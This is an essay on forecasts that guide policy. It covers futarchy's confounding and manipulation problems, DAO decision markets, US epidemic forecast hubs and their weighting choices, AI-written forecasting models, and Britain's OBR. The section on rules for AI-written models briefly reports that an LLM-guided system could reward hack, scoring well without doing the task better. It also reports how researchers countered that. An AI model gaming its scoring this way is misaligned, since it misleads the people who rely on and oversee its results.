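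The bill passes half the time, and the economy is weak in 90% of those cases. The chance of a recession if the bill passes is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 56%. If it fails, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%. An official who read the difference between these forecasts as the bill's effect would conclude that the bill raises the risk by 32 percentage points.

No trader has made a mistake here. Suppose a contract pays $1 if there is a recession and is refunded if the bill doesn't pass. A trader who knows the bill has no effect would still buy at 40 cents, because when the bill passes, a recession follows 56% of the time. Traders like her push the price up to 56 cents. Even if the bill cut the risk of recession by ten points in either economy, the forecasts would be 46% with it and 24% without it, so it would still look harmful.

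The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in general form. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives a version involving hidden motives. Suppose Tesla's board would do slightly better with a new chief executive, but traders have heard that the board's chair may hate Elon Musk enough to wreck the company. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, so traders expect a lower share price if he goes, even though replacing him would by itself raise it.

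Hanson had listed "Correlation Is Not Causation" among the 33 objections in his paper. One of his answers was to let the market decide, so that the decision no longer reveals an official's private information. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, replied with an example about two coins. The organiser of a market will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but B's contract is worth more if somebody may discover which way B lands before the market closes. Its holders would then win $1 if B always lands heads, but get their money back if it always lands tails, because B's price would collapse and the organiser would flip A.

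Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix this as long as low prices trigger refunds. A trader who gets her money back when a policy is rejected has no reason to price in what it would have done in that case.

### Repairs and what they cost

Bolton Bailey, a reader of Dynomight's, ran the coin experiment with real traders, who priced coin B far above coin A. But Bailey revealed the truth about B a day before the close, and the closing prices were right. Dynomight then proposed a harder version, in which each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market ends and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about B. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that B's price would then stay well above 59 cents until the end. It works out to about 74 cents. Even if B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its price would be about 62 cents, so the organiser could end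 up flipping a much worse coin than A.

Hanson replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. He would avoid this by announcing the time of the decision just before making it, and by letting people with inside information trade. If the right time to decide is uncertain, he would run a market at each possible moment with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the three options.

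In the recession example, suppose traders already know that the economy is weak and Parliament votes immediately. Both forecasts are then 60%, and the bill correctly appears to have no effect. Voting immediately seems workable for a vaccine order with a fixed date, but is much harder for a bill that spends a year in committee while ministers watch the economy. Letting insiders trade would also mean letting ministers and their staff trade, which Congress is trying to forbid. Hanson's suggestion for central banks, to publish the information that officials now receive privately, is more attractive. It would improve the forecast and make it easier for the public to check, though officials could still hide their motives.

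Random adoption removes the bias. If a coin toss decides whether the bill passes, a weak economy is no more likely when it passes than when it fails, and both forecasts are 40%. Deciding every law this way would be absurd, so one design uses chance only occasionally. In nine cases out of ten, say, the exchange refunds all bets and the government follows the prices. In the tenth, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Traders earn money only in the random cases, so they have a reason to forecast the policy's real effect. But the government would still adopt or reject one policy in ten at random. David Estlund's point that hardly anyone would feel bound by a law chosen by a coin toss applies to families whose school closed that way.

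The remaining fix is to add conditions. Separate markets for a weak and a strong economy would show 60% in the weak case and 20% in the strong case, with or without the bill, so the average would be 40% either way. This works only if someone has identified every important common cause, and each added condition splits the traders among more markets.

Hanson and Dynomight disagree mainly about how often a government could prevent new information from arriving between the price and the decision. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices sceptically, as one piece of evidence, like observational statistics. That seems the right default. A ministry that wants to set policy by these prices should first show that it can meet Hanson's conditions.

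### Organisations that already govern this way

The main users of futarchy are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), cryptocurrency groups whose members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they own. The leading example, MetaDAO, began in November 2023 and measures welfare by the price of its own token. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains that each proposal gets a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and succeeds if the pass price exceeds the fail price by a set margin, 3% in the article's example.

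In July 2024 MetaDAO's founders asked to sell a couple of million dollars' worth of tokens to pay for engineers and an office. According to CoinDesk (2024), traders valued the token at $435 if the proposal passed and $386 if it failed, so it passed. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* describes a safeguard that makes a last-minute burst of buying much less useful. The decision rule uses an average price over time, and the price that counts towards the average can move only by a limited amount each minute, typically 1% to 5% of the current price.

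The sums were small at first. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million of trading on the platform after its second version launched in May 2024. Another DAO, Sanctum, drew 1,648 participants over four decisions, more than two much better-known DAOs drew in 2024, although Galaxy warns that some probably joined hoping for a token giveaway. By October 2026, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, less than half the planned cost of the 1976 swine flu program.

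Some organisations have been cautious about futarchy. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* reported that Jito and Drift, two well-known projects that had tried MetaDAO, also kept pages for ordinary token voting. A founder of MetaDAO admitted underestimating how hard the system would be to learn. MetaDAO's revenue also fell from $2.52 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*.

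A 2026 dispute over Ranger Finance shows what the system does for investors. Ranger had raised $8 million through a token sale and was then accused of misreporting its revenue to attract buyers. SolanaFloor (2026) reports that token holders used a MetaDAO decision market to wind up Ranger's treasury and get funds back. This protected investors quickly, but traders only had to judge whether their tokens would be worth more with the money returned, and this rule gives an accused team no hearing.

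The other dispute concerned P2P.me, a payments company raising money through MetaDAO. BeInCrypto's *P2P.me Faces Insider Trading Allegations Over Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that, before the sale opened to the public, the company bet $20,000 on Polymarket that it would reach its $6 million target. The company called this a show of confidence and sold the position. Blockworks Research's *P2P’s costly stunt* noted that holders who lost trust could use the market to liquidate the treasury within three months, and would lose at most about 8.9% of what they paid.

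### How a proposer could buy a decision

Hanson expects manipulators to lose because other traders profit by betting against them. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that refunds weaken this defence. Its numerical examples are hypothetical but useful.

A consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. Traders think the token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed, and the proposal wins only if the pass price is at least $1.02. The consultant offers to buy at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents a token. If sceptics sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 and collects $1 million. They would have to sell him 25 million tokens to wipe out his profit. If they defeat the proposal, the exchange refunds his trades, and he loses only the cost of submitting it.

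A supplier could also threaten to leave the organisation worse off if its proposal fails. Suppose it asks for $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 and says it will withdraw its support if refused. The "fail" price drops, and the overpriced contract passes. The price is accurate, since the organisation would be worse off after a refusal. But an organisation known never to pay would not receive such threats, and comparing two prices for one proposal leaves out that benefit of refusing.

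The post concludes that people must screen proposals before trading begins, and that those people could then block their rivals' proposals and admit their own. One commenter thought the danger of manipulation was mostly theoretical. He held tokens in another DAO, which had been asked to hire a developer at above the market rate. The hire might have cost 1% or 2% of the DAO's value, but he would have priced the token 5% to 10% lower if the request passed, because approval would show that the DAO had started hiring for political reasons. If enough holders think like this, they will sell heavily to a manipulator. But a government can't count on them to do so, especially when a vaccine maker stands to gain more from one order than most traders can afford to stake.

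### What AI forecasters change

Few prediction markets offer conditional contracts, partly because refunds are inconvenient and partly because gamblers prefer sports. AI forecasters avoid both problems because they don't take bets. Alexander reports that three companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already offer conditional forecasts. A ministry could spend an afternoon asking an AI to forecast the effects of a hundred different school-closure plans, whereas traders would only take an interest in a few.

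The forecasts may not be good enough to rely on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test, some AI forecasters did worse on conditional questions, seemingly in part because they misunderstood what a condition was. The experts Alexander interviewed thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether AI forecasters were better than an average smart person, though they expect gradual improvement. AI systems' parity on ordinary questions is therefore little evidence of how well they can make the forecasts that futarchy needs.

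AI does make it more practical to repair conditional forecasts by adding conditions. Ten yes-or-no facts about the economy, the war or the government produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Nobody could attract traders to that many markets, but an AI can forecast all of them with somewhat more computing. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no study of how well it works.

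Such forecasts are hard to score. If a ministry scores an AI only on the occasions when the spending bill passed, the best answer is 56%. An AI that answered 40% because it had worked out that the bill does nothing would get a worse expected Brier score (0.272 against 0.246). A good record on conditional questions could therefore come from skill at guessing why governments act.

The Forecasting Research Institute is getting around this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them measure the decision's true effect and compare it with an AI's forecast. In a game like the recession example, they could force the bill through in a strong economy and see that nothing changed. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast, but sees no obvious reason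 why the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting should be different there than in a game. One reason to doubt this is that the players in a game don't read the forecasts and react to them. Randomised trials of real policies would be a useful second test, since they also reveal a decision's effect.

### Who writes the welfare measure

In his slogan, Hanson promises to keep democracy for questions of value. Citizens would have equal votes only when choosing the representatives who define W. Whether that gives them enough say depends on how much the definition of W determines, which is a great deal.

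One of Hanson's simple measures adds up the square roots of the incomes of different groups. If one group has an income of 100 and another has 25, the measure is 10 + 5, or 15. Raising the richer group's income by 21 brings it to 16, and so does raising the poorer group's by only 11. An extra 11 for the poorer group therefore counts as much as an extra 21 for the richer one. Someone would also have to choose how much to discount the future and what weight to give foreigners, for whom Hanson suggests 10%. These choices are among the most divisive in politics, and few voters would recognise them in a formula.

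Representatives could also cheat by writing a favourite road into the measure of national welfare, so that any plan to build it appeared to raise welfare. Hanson would have courts strike out such terms, and thinks that at worst the result would be something like ordinary democracy. He even suggests that a government threatened with overthrow could appease powerful groups by giving more weight to the outcomes they favour. That might keep the peace, but the measure would then partly reflect which groups could make threats.

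Most decisions are too small to move a national measure. Hanson's solution is for markets to approve general rules, such as a rule to build any stadium that raises forecasts of regional welfare or stadium profits. Speculators would then approve the narrower measure, though citizens had voted only on the national one, W. A town that valued its old stadium for reasons other than profit would have to persuade the country's representatives to change W.

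Whoever measures W would have power too. Polymarket sends disputes over outcomes to a network whose token holders vote. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, notes that a small group of large holders often settles these disputes. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, lists manipulated temperature readings among the recent betting scandals. Hanson proposes that several agencies measure welfare separately and that the government use the median. This is sensible and would also work for the ministry's count of hospital admissions.

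### Who can contest a forecast

In futarchy, a person who thinks a forecast is wrong can bet against it. "It's a great democratic institution that everybody's allowed to participate," Hanson told Roytburg. He answers the complaint that the rich would have more say by pointing out that they lose money if they bet without knowing more than others. He is also willing to cap how much each person can bet.

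That is a fair reply about accuracy, but it offers little to a mother who thinks the forecast is right and the closure is wrong, because she has nothing to bet on. She may need $100,000 to propose a different law. She also can't find out why the traders favoured the closure, because the market produces only a price. Hanson counts this as a mild advantage, since voters who enjoy their illusions about policy need not confront what speculators believe. For anyone who thinks a government owes people reasons they could accept, it is one of futarchy's worst features. An AI forecaster could at least publish its reasoning, even if that reasoning doesn't always support its forecast.

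DAOs avoid most of these problems. Nearly all token holders want the token's price to rise, so they hardly need to argue about the measure. They have usually governed themselves by wealth anyway, and someone who dislikes a decision can sell and leave, whereas families can't sell their place in a school district. Among public bodies, central banks come closest to avoiding these problems, as Hanson recognised, because most people accept that they should aim for low inflation, low unemployment and steady growth. He would run three markets each week, on raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them alone. Still, specialists disagree about how much unemployment is worth accepting to reduce inflation, and an elected government would have to set that trade-off in public.

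### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Let r(p) be the chance of an event after a forecaster publishes the probability p. The forecast is accurate only if r(p) = p.

Some forecasts are self-defeating. If people take more care as the published risk of an outbreak rises, the actual risk after a forecast of p, r(p), might be 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% would then reduce the risk to 30%, and a forecast of 10% would leave it at 55%. Only a forecast of 40% is accurate, because it leaves the risk at 40%. An accurate forecast always exists if people respond gradually, but may not if the response is a sudden jump, which is why no single forecast could be accurate under the rule that closed schools at 60%. Futarchy avoids this problem by publishing one forecast for closing schools and another for keeping them open, and both can be accurate.

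Futarchy does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose firms read that the chance of a recession is 56% if the spending bill passes and 24% if it fails. They may stop hiring when the bill passes, which would help cause a recession even if the bill would otherwise have had no effect. The misleading forecast would then score better than it deserved.

Scoring forecasts on accuracy can reward the worse result. A bank's customers might stay calm if the published chance of failure is below 30%, in which case the bank fails 5% of the time. At 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and it fails 98% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 98% are both perfectly accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.0196. Lower is better, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would publish 98%. Somebody has to tell her to publish 5%, and a person with that authority could also tell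 her to publish a comforting number when the bank is about to fail.

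## The US epidemic forecast hubs and the choice of equal weights

US epidemic forecasts have much less power over policy than forecasts would under futarchy. During the respiratory virus season, dozens of teams predict each week how many people will be hospitalized, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes one combined forecast, which officials are free to ignore. Since 2020, most of these combined forecasts have counted every model equally, mainly for the sake of accuracy rather than fairness to the teams. Researchers tested the alternatives and found that equal weights were usually a safer way to be accurate.

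### How a forecast hub works

CDC began with influenza. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, many influenza models existed in the early 2010s, but most teams published their results months or years late, predicted different things and measured their accuracy in different ways. CDC therefore started a contest, now called FluSight, in the 2013–14 season and has run it every season since except 2020–21, when there was little influenza.

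In April 2020 CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub on similar lines. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* counts 110 models from more than 90 teams by May 2022. Teams could use any data or code but had to submit their forecasts in a common format. They predicted deaths, cases or hospital admissions in each state up to four weeks ahead. A forecast of deaths consisted of 23 quantiles, which together show how uncertain the team is. If a team's 90% quantile is 150 deaths, the team thinks there is a 90% chance of 150 deaths or fewer.

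The COVID-19 Forecast Hub published rules that excluded incomplete or impossible forecasts, such as one with more deaths than the state had people. Every Tuesday its staff combined the eligible forecasts into an ensemble, a single forecast made from several models. CDC staff checked the result, and the agency published it on Thursday.

### How accurate the death forecasts were

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The models included the hub's ensemble and a simple baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay at last week's level, with some uncertainty.

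Their measure was the weighted interval score, a proper scoring rule for forecasts made of quantiles. It multiplies the distance between each quantile and the actual number by 2τ if the actual number is higher and by 2(1 − τ) otherwise, where τ is the quantile's level (0.9 for the 90% quantile). The score is the average of these results over all the quantiles, and lower is better.

Suppose two teams both forecast a median of 100 hospital admissions. The cautious team's 10% and 90% quantiles are 80 and 150, and the confident team's are 95 and 110. If 102 people enter hospital, the confident team does better, scoring 1.7 to the cautious team's 5.3 (lower is better). If 130 people do, the confident team does much worse, scoring 24.3 to the cautious team's 14.7.

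Cramer and colleagues divided each model's score by the baseline's, after adjusting for the difficulty of the forecasts it had made:

| Model | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| The hub's ensemble | 0.61 |
| Best individual model (University of Massachusetts) | 0.63 |
| Second-best individual model (Dean Karlen) | 0.64 |
| Third-best individual model (Oliver Wyman) | 0.72 |
| Baseline | 1.00 |
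| Least accurate model | 3.17 |

Of the 26 models other than the ensemble and the baseline, 17 beat the baseline. Open entry helped, since Karlen is a physicist in British Columbia and Oliver Wyman is a consulting firm. The ensemble gave the best forecast for a particular state and week less often than any other model, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one that beat the baseline in every location. An official who has to use a forecast every week would probably prefer the ensemble to a less reliable model that is occasionally the best.

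The ensemble's lead over the best individual model was only about 3%. But in April 2020 nobody knew which model would turn out best, and an official who relied on a single model could easily have chosen a bad one.

The lead was small partly because the models tended to make similar errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) found that the errors of models forecasting COVID-19 cases for the hub had an average correlation of about 0.60. Within groups of similar models, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.91. They attribute this to the small range of methods and the teams' reliance on the same surveillance data.

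Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 independent and unbiased models, each only 5% better than the baseline, would together have 97% less error than the baseline. The correct figure is roughly 82%, because averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the variance of the error by 28 but divides the typical size of the error only by the square root of 28, about 5.3. Their main point still holds. With a correlation of 0.60, 28 models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. The median model had an absolute error of 0.87 relative to the baseline, so 1.6 independent models of that quality would have an error of about 0.68, close to the real ensemble's 0.66. The agreement is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the errors from forecasts of deaths.

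### Why the hub counted teams equally

At first the hub averaged the teams' forecasts. In late July 2020 it switched to the median at each quantile, because a few teams occasionally submitted extreme forecasts. If five teams forecast 90, 100, 110, 120 and 5,000 deaths, the average is 1,084 and the median is 110. Something like this happened in February 2021, when Ohio reported a large backlog of old deaths at once and some models treated it as a sudden surge.

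Using the median left open whether accurate teams should count for more. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared equal weights with "trained" ensembles, which use the teams' records. Their main trained rule worked like this:

1. Each week, find the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks.
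2. Give each model a weight proportional to e^(−θs), where s is its error relative to the baseline. The number θ sets how much a good record counts. If θ is 0, all ten models count equally. If it is 5, a model with an error of 0.6 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an error of 1.0.
3. Choose the θ that would have worked best over those 12 weeks.
4. Take the weighted median, the value at which the models on the low side first add up to half of the total weight.

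On forecasts up to April 2021, this rule beat equal weights for both cases and deaths. The researchers then tested the rule, unchanged, on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. It still beat equal weights for deaths but did worse for cases.

Ray and colleagues think the difference arose because deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so teams could use case numbers to forecast deaths. The teams that were good at forecasting deaths stayed good, and the trained ensemble beat the equal median in nearly every week. Cases have no comparable early signal. The best model for cases stopped contributing in June 2021, and the rule shifted weight to Karlen's. In July, Karlen's was the only model in the hub that predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and the rule gave it more weight just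 as its forecasts began to fail. Within weeks it had the worst score. Something similar happened with a different model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

In a European hub, weighting models by their past performance did worse for both cases and deaths. Roughly half of the models covered only a few countries, so using only the ten best could leave a country with very few forecasts.

The researchers concluded that an equally weighted median is a good choice when teams' relative performance is unstable, and that unequal weights can help when some teams have a stable record. Following this advice, the hub used equal weights for cases and hospital admissions, and from November 2021 it weighted death forecasts by past performance. In January 2022 it also capped any one model's weight at 30%, after finding that a cap of 20% or 30% would have greatly improved case forecasts weighted by past performance.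 The Good Judgment Project gained from much more unequal weights, but its best forecasters stayed good from year to year.

The hub therefore chose equal weights for accuracy, and they are also easier to explain. An official can tell a reporter that half of the models expect more cases than the forecast and half expect fewer. To explain the trained ensemble, she would have to describe the scores, the 12 weeks and θ. Equal weights also avoid suspicion of favouritism. The hub's organisers worked at the University of Massachusetts, as did the team behind the best individual model of deaths, which the trained rule weighted heavily. Public scores and a published formula answer that suspicion well, but only for people willing to check them.

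Equal weighting treats the modelling teams equally, but a nursing home resident in Ohio has no say under either weighting rule. Having no say matters less when a forecast only informs decisions, but it gives her a stronger claim to be told when the forecasts are unreliable.

### When the forecasts failed

The ensembles were weakest when an epidemic changed direction. Cramer and colleagues found that the death forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the range meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so less than 80% of the time. Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts.

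In September 2021 the hub stopped publishing official forecasts of cases more than one week ahead, and of hospital admissions more than 14 days ahead. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) explained the decision in public, citing "repeated, sustained lapses in accuracy" at key points in the larger waves. The hub kept producing the four-week forecasts, so outsiders could still check whether they improved, but labelled them as research not meant for public health decisions. It stopped collecting case forecasts in February 2023 and closed in May 2024. CDC has since coordinated its own hub for COVID-19 hospital admissions.

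Withdrawing the forecasts had a drawback, because hospitals would most like to know about a surge a month ahead. But a forecast that fails mainly at the start of a surge could be worse than none, since it would reassure hospitals just when they should be hiring nurses. The teams also helped examine what had gone wrong. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts, and its co-authors include Karlen and other modellers whose forecasts it evaluated.

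FluSight has had similar problems, and CDC reports them openly. Its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) states that the ensemble failed to anticipate both the rise in admissions in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. In Germany, *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (2026) found that many models predicted severe infections would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February.

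WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reports CDC's claim that a forecasting site launched in October identifies state-level peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches did. If this is true, the site would help with the hubs' worst weakness. The best test would be to score it at the end of the season, as CDC already does with FluSight.

### Forecasting models written by AI

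*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) described a new kind of competitor, a Google system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, a computer scores it on past data, and the language model then tries to improve the programs that did well. The forecasts come from the final software, not directly from the language model. The researchers reported that 14 of the resulting strategies beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble over a three-week test period. Over the whole 2024–25 season, their model's average error was 25.9, 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.1.

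That comparison was unfair to the ensemble because the Google researchers ran their model after the season, on corrected data. Hospitals often correct their figures, especially after holidays. If a state first reported 100 admissions for a week and later raised the number to 160, the hub's teams would have had to forecast from the 100, while Google's model would have used the 160. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure was later revised. When the revision was 1% or less, Google's model and the ensemble were equally accurate. When it was more than a quarter, Google's model had 31% less error. Bracher and Funk conclude that access to corrected data explains virtually all of the improvement, though they consider it impressive that the model matched the ensemble.

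Bracher and Funk had both helped write the hub's study of weights, so they had some stake in the ensemble's reputation. But they could do their analysis only because the Google researchers gave them the data. In the 2025–26 season, Google submitted forecasts in real time, when nobody could have seen the corrections. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report that a combination of AI-written models consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. Nicholas Reich, whose laboratory ran the original hub, is a co-author. Bracher and Funk readily acknowledge that the system led the rankings for all three diseases.

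CDC's evaluation of the influenza season covered 39 models that had submitted enough forecasts. The agency's ensemble came seventh. Google's came first, according to *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026).

One winning season is not enough to justify a health ministry publishing only Google's forecast. Bracher and Funk warn that models' relative performance can change markedly over time, as it did with Karlen's model. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons, while CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Still, equal weights reduce accuracy when a few models really are better. The influenza ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth out of 17 the following season. If Google's model keeps winning, accuracy will no longer justify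 giving it the same weight as the others.

### Rules for an AI-written model

The hub never asked how teams wrote their code, so an AI-written model should be able to enter on the same terms as any other, provided that it submits forecasts before the event. Open entry already lets in weak models, but one bad forecast does not easily shift a median. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first of those seasons.

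A large group of similar forecasts can shift an equally weighted median. Suppose five independent teams forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 admissions, so the median is 120. If six more teams use the same AI system and all forecast about 180, the median of the eleven becomes about 180. Limiting each team to one model, as the COVID-19 hub did for its ensemble, would not prevent this, because the six teams are separate. The hub could instead group models whose errors are highly correlated and give each group one vote, which would make the median 125. Ray and colleagues suggest grouping similar models, as do Dudley and Eisenberg. The rule would apply equally to university teams that use near-identical methods, so it would not single out AI.

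Documentation should be stricter when a model has more influence. Martinson and colleagues found that their system could reward hack, or score well without doing the task better. They prevented this by measuring errors on a logarithmic scale. They also used an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was meant to implement. A hub that relies heavily on such a model should have people check the judge's work, require the team to keep the code and data behind each week's forecast, and record every version change, since an AI system can rewrite a model overnight. A named person at the company should be able to explain a forecast and withdraw it.

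A new model should start with the same weight as every other model. Its weight could increase after several seasons, including some with sharp turns, if weighting improved the ensemble in a test fixed in advance. The 30% cap would then be sensible, because it would stop one company from deciding the median alone and reduce the damage if that company withdrew, as the team behind the best case-forecasting model did in June 2021.

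The system's developers present it as a way around the shortage of modellers, so agencies may also be tempted to stop paying university teams. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast more accurately. Weak teams dropping out may explain part of this, but the finding suggests that experience takes years to replace.

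## Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Officials who use the US epidemic hubs can ignore the forecasts without explaining why. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a much stronger position. The law requires it to forecast the economy and government borrowing, and the government adopts its forecasts as the official ones when the chancellor, the finance minister, presents the annual budget. Its forecasts are about as accurate as those of private economists, so its authority must come largely from something other than greater accuracy.

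### Why ministers stopped writing their own forecasts

Until 2010 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, wrote the official forecasts, so a chancellor who wanted to spend more could assume that the economy would grow faster. Conway writes in *OBR* that the Treasury kept missing its forecasts and that Gordon Brown, chancellor from 1997 to 2007, repeatedly borrowed more than he had promised. A new coalition government set up the OBR in 2010, partly to remove the risk of political interference (Atkins, *The OBR's forecast performance*, 2023). Parliament established it in law the next year.

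The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) sets out its duties. It must publish at least two forecasts a year and check annually whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal mandate, the borrowing target that ministers set for themselves. It also certifies the government's estimates of what each tax or spending measure will cost. The law requires it to be objective, transparent and impartial, and forbids it to examine alternative policies or comment on whether the government's policies are good.

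This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour, in which scientists supply probabilities and others decide what to do. But the OBR still has to make judgements that favour some policies over others. Since November 2025 it has counted a policy's effect on the economy's productive capacity only if the effect reaches 0.1% by the last year of the five-year forecast. A school reform whose benefits take fifteen years to appear therefore counts only as a cost in the forecast. The OBR thought that the extra public investment in the October 2024 budget could eventually raise the economy's capacity by 1.1%, but that the budget as a whole would add almost nothing to output by the end of the five years.

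The chancellor nominates the three people who run the OBR, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee has to approve them. In 2026 the committee confirmed the economist Jonathan Haskel as chair, saying that he had the necessary competence and "personal independence", according to the OBR (2026). The Treasury funds the OBR but has fixed its budget at about £6.4 million a year until 2028, which makes it harder to punish an unwelcome forecast. Outside members review the OBR's work every year, and it has had three external reviews. Its leaders say that ministers and officials did not pressure them to change their conclusions in 2025–26.

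### How accurate the forecasts have been

The OBR must also assess its own accuracy every year. MNI, a financial news service, quotes the 2025 assessment, which covers the record since 2010. On average, the OBR's forecasts of annual growth were 0.4 percentage points too low one year ahead, 0.3 points too high two years ahead and 0.7 points too high five years ahead. Outside forecasters were on average 0.5 points too low one year ahead and 0.6 points too high five years ahead. These averages show the direction of the errors better than their size, because a forecast two points too high cancels one two points too low.

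The OBR's independence therefore did not remove optimism from its medium-term forecasts, which matter a great deal for a government's budget. But private economists, who don't answer to ministers, have been almost as optimistic, so political pressure is unlikely to be the cause.

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares its forecasts for 2024 with the average of outside forecasts made at about the same time:

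| | Actual | OBR, one year ahead | Others, one year ahead | OBR, two years ahead | Others, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2024 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Inflation, 2024 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Borrowing, 2024–25, as a share of GDP | 5.2% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The OBR did better than the other forecasters on growth one year ahead and much worse on inflation two years ahead. All of them badly underestimated borrowing. In March 2024 the OBR expected the government to borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but the actual figure was £152 billion.

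Only part of that £65 billion gap was due to bad forecasting. Tax receipts came in almost exactly as expected, but spending was £64 billion higher. About £26 billion came from decisions ministers made after the forecast, because the OBR has to base its forecasts on the government's stated plans. Another £18 billion came from higher inflation and interest rates than the OBR expected. Most of the rest, about £19 billion, came from errors in its forecasts of particular kinds of spending. For instance, it seems to have expected departments to leave more of their investment budgets unspent than they did.

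A borrowing forecast can also be accurate when the economic forecast behind it is poor, because large errors can cancel out. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) found that inflation in 2022–23 was 8.2 percentage points higher than the OBR had forecast in March 2021, the largest miss in its history. Unexpected economic conditions, mainly that inflation, raised both tax receipts and spending by about £88 billion, with almost no net effect on borrowing.

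The comparison with the Treasury's old forecasts is less clear. Conway pointed out early on that the OBR's first year-ahead growth forecast was off by 1.4%, while the Treasury's average error since 1990 had been 1.3%, but this is a tiny difference based on one OBR forecast. Atkins, writing for the OBR after thirteen years, found that its average errors were larger than the Treasury's at every horizon because of the pandemic. But in a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government cited the same study for the claim that the OBR's forecasts of growth and borrowing have "typically been more accurate" than the Treasury's. Both could be true if the OBR did better in most years and much worse in 2020, when no forecaster could have known that the economy would shut down.

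### September 2022: tax cuts without a forecast

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been chancellor for less than three weeks, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, on top of an expensive scheme to subsidise energy bills. The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it, but he announced the cuts without publishing a forecast.

The pound fell to about $1.03 on 26 September, its lowest ever against the dollar. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from under 4% to about 5% in less than a week. Many pension funds had borrowed against their bonds and had to sell them as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds to halt this cycle of forced sales. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October. His successor reversed most of the tax cuts three days later, and the prime minister,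 Liz Truss, announced her resignation on 20 October.

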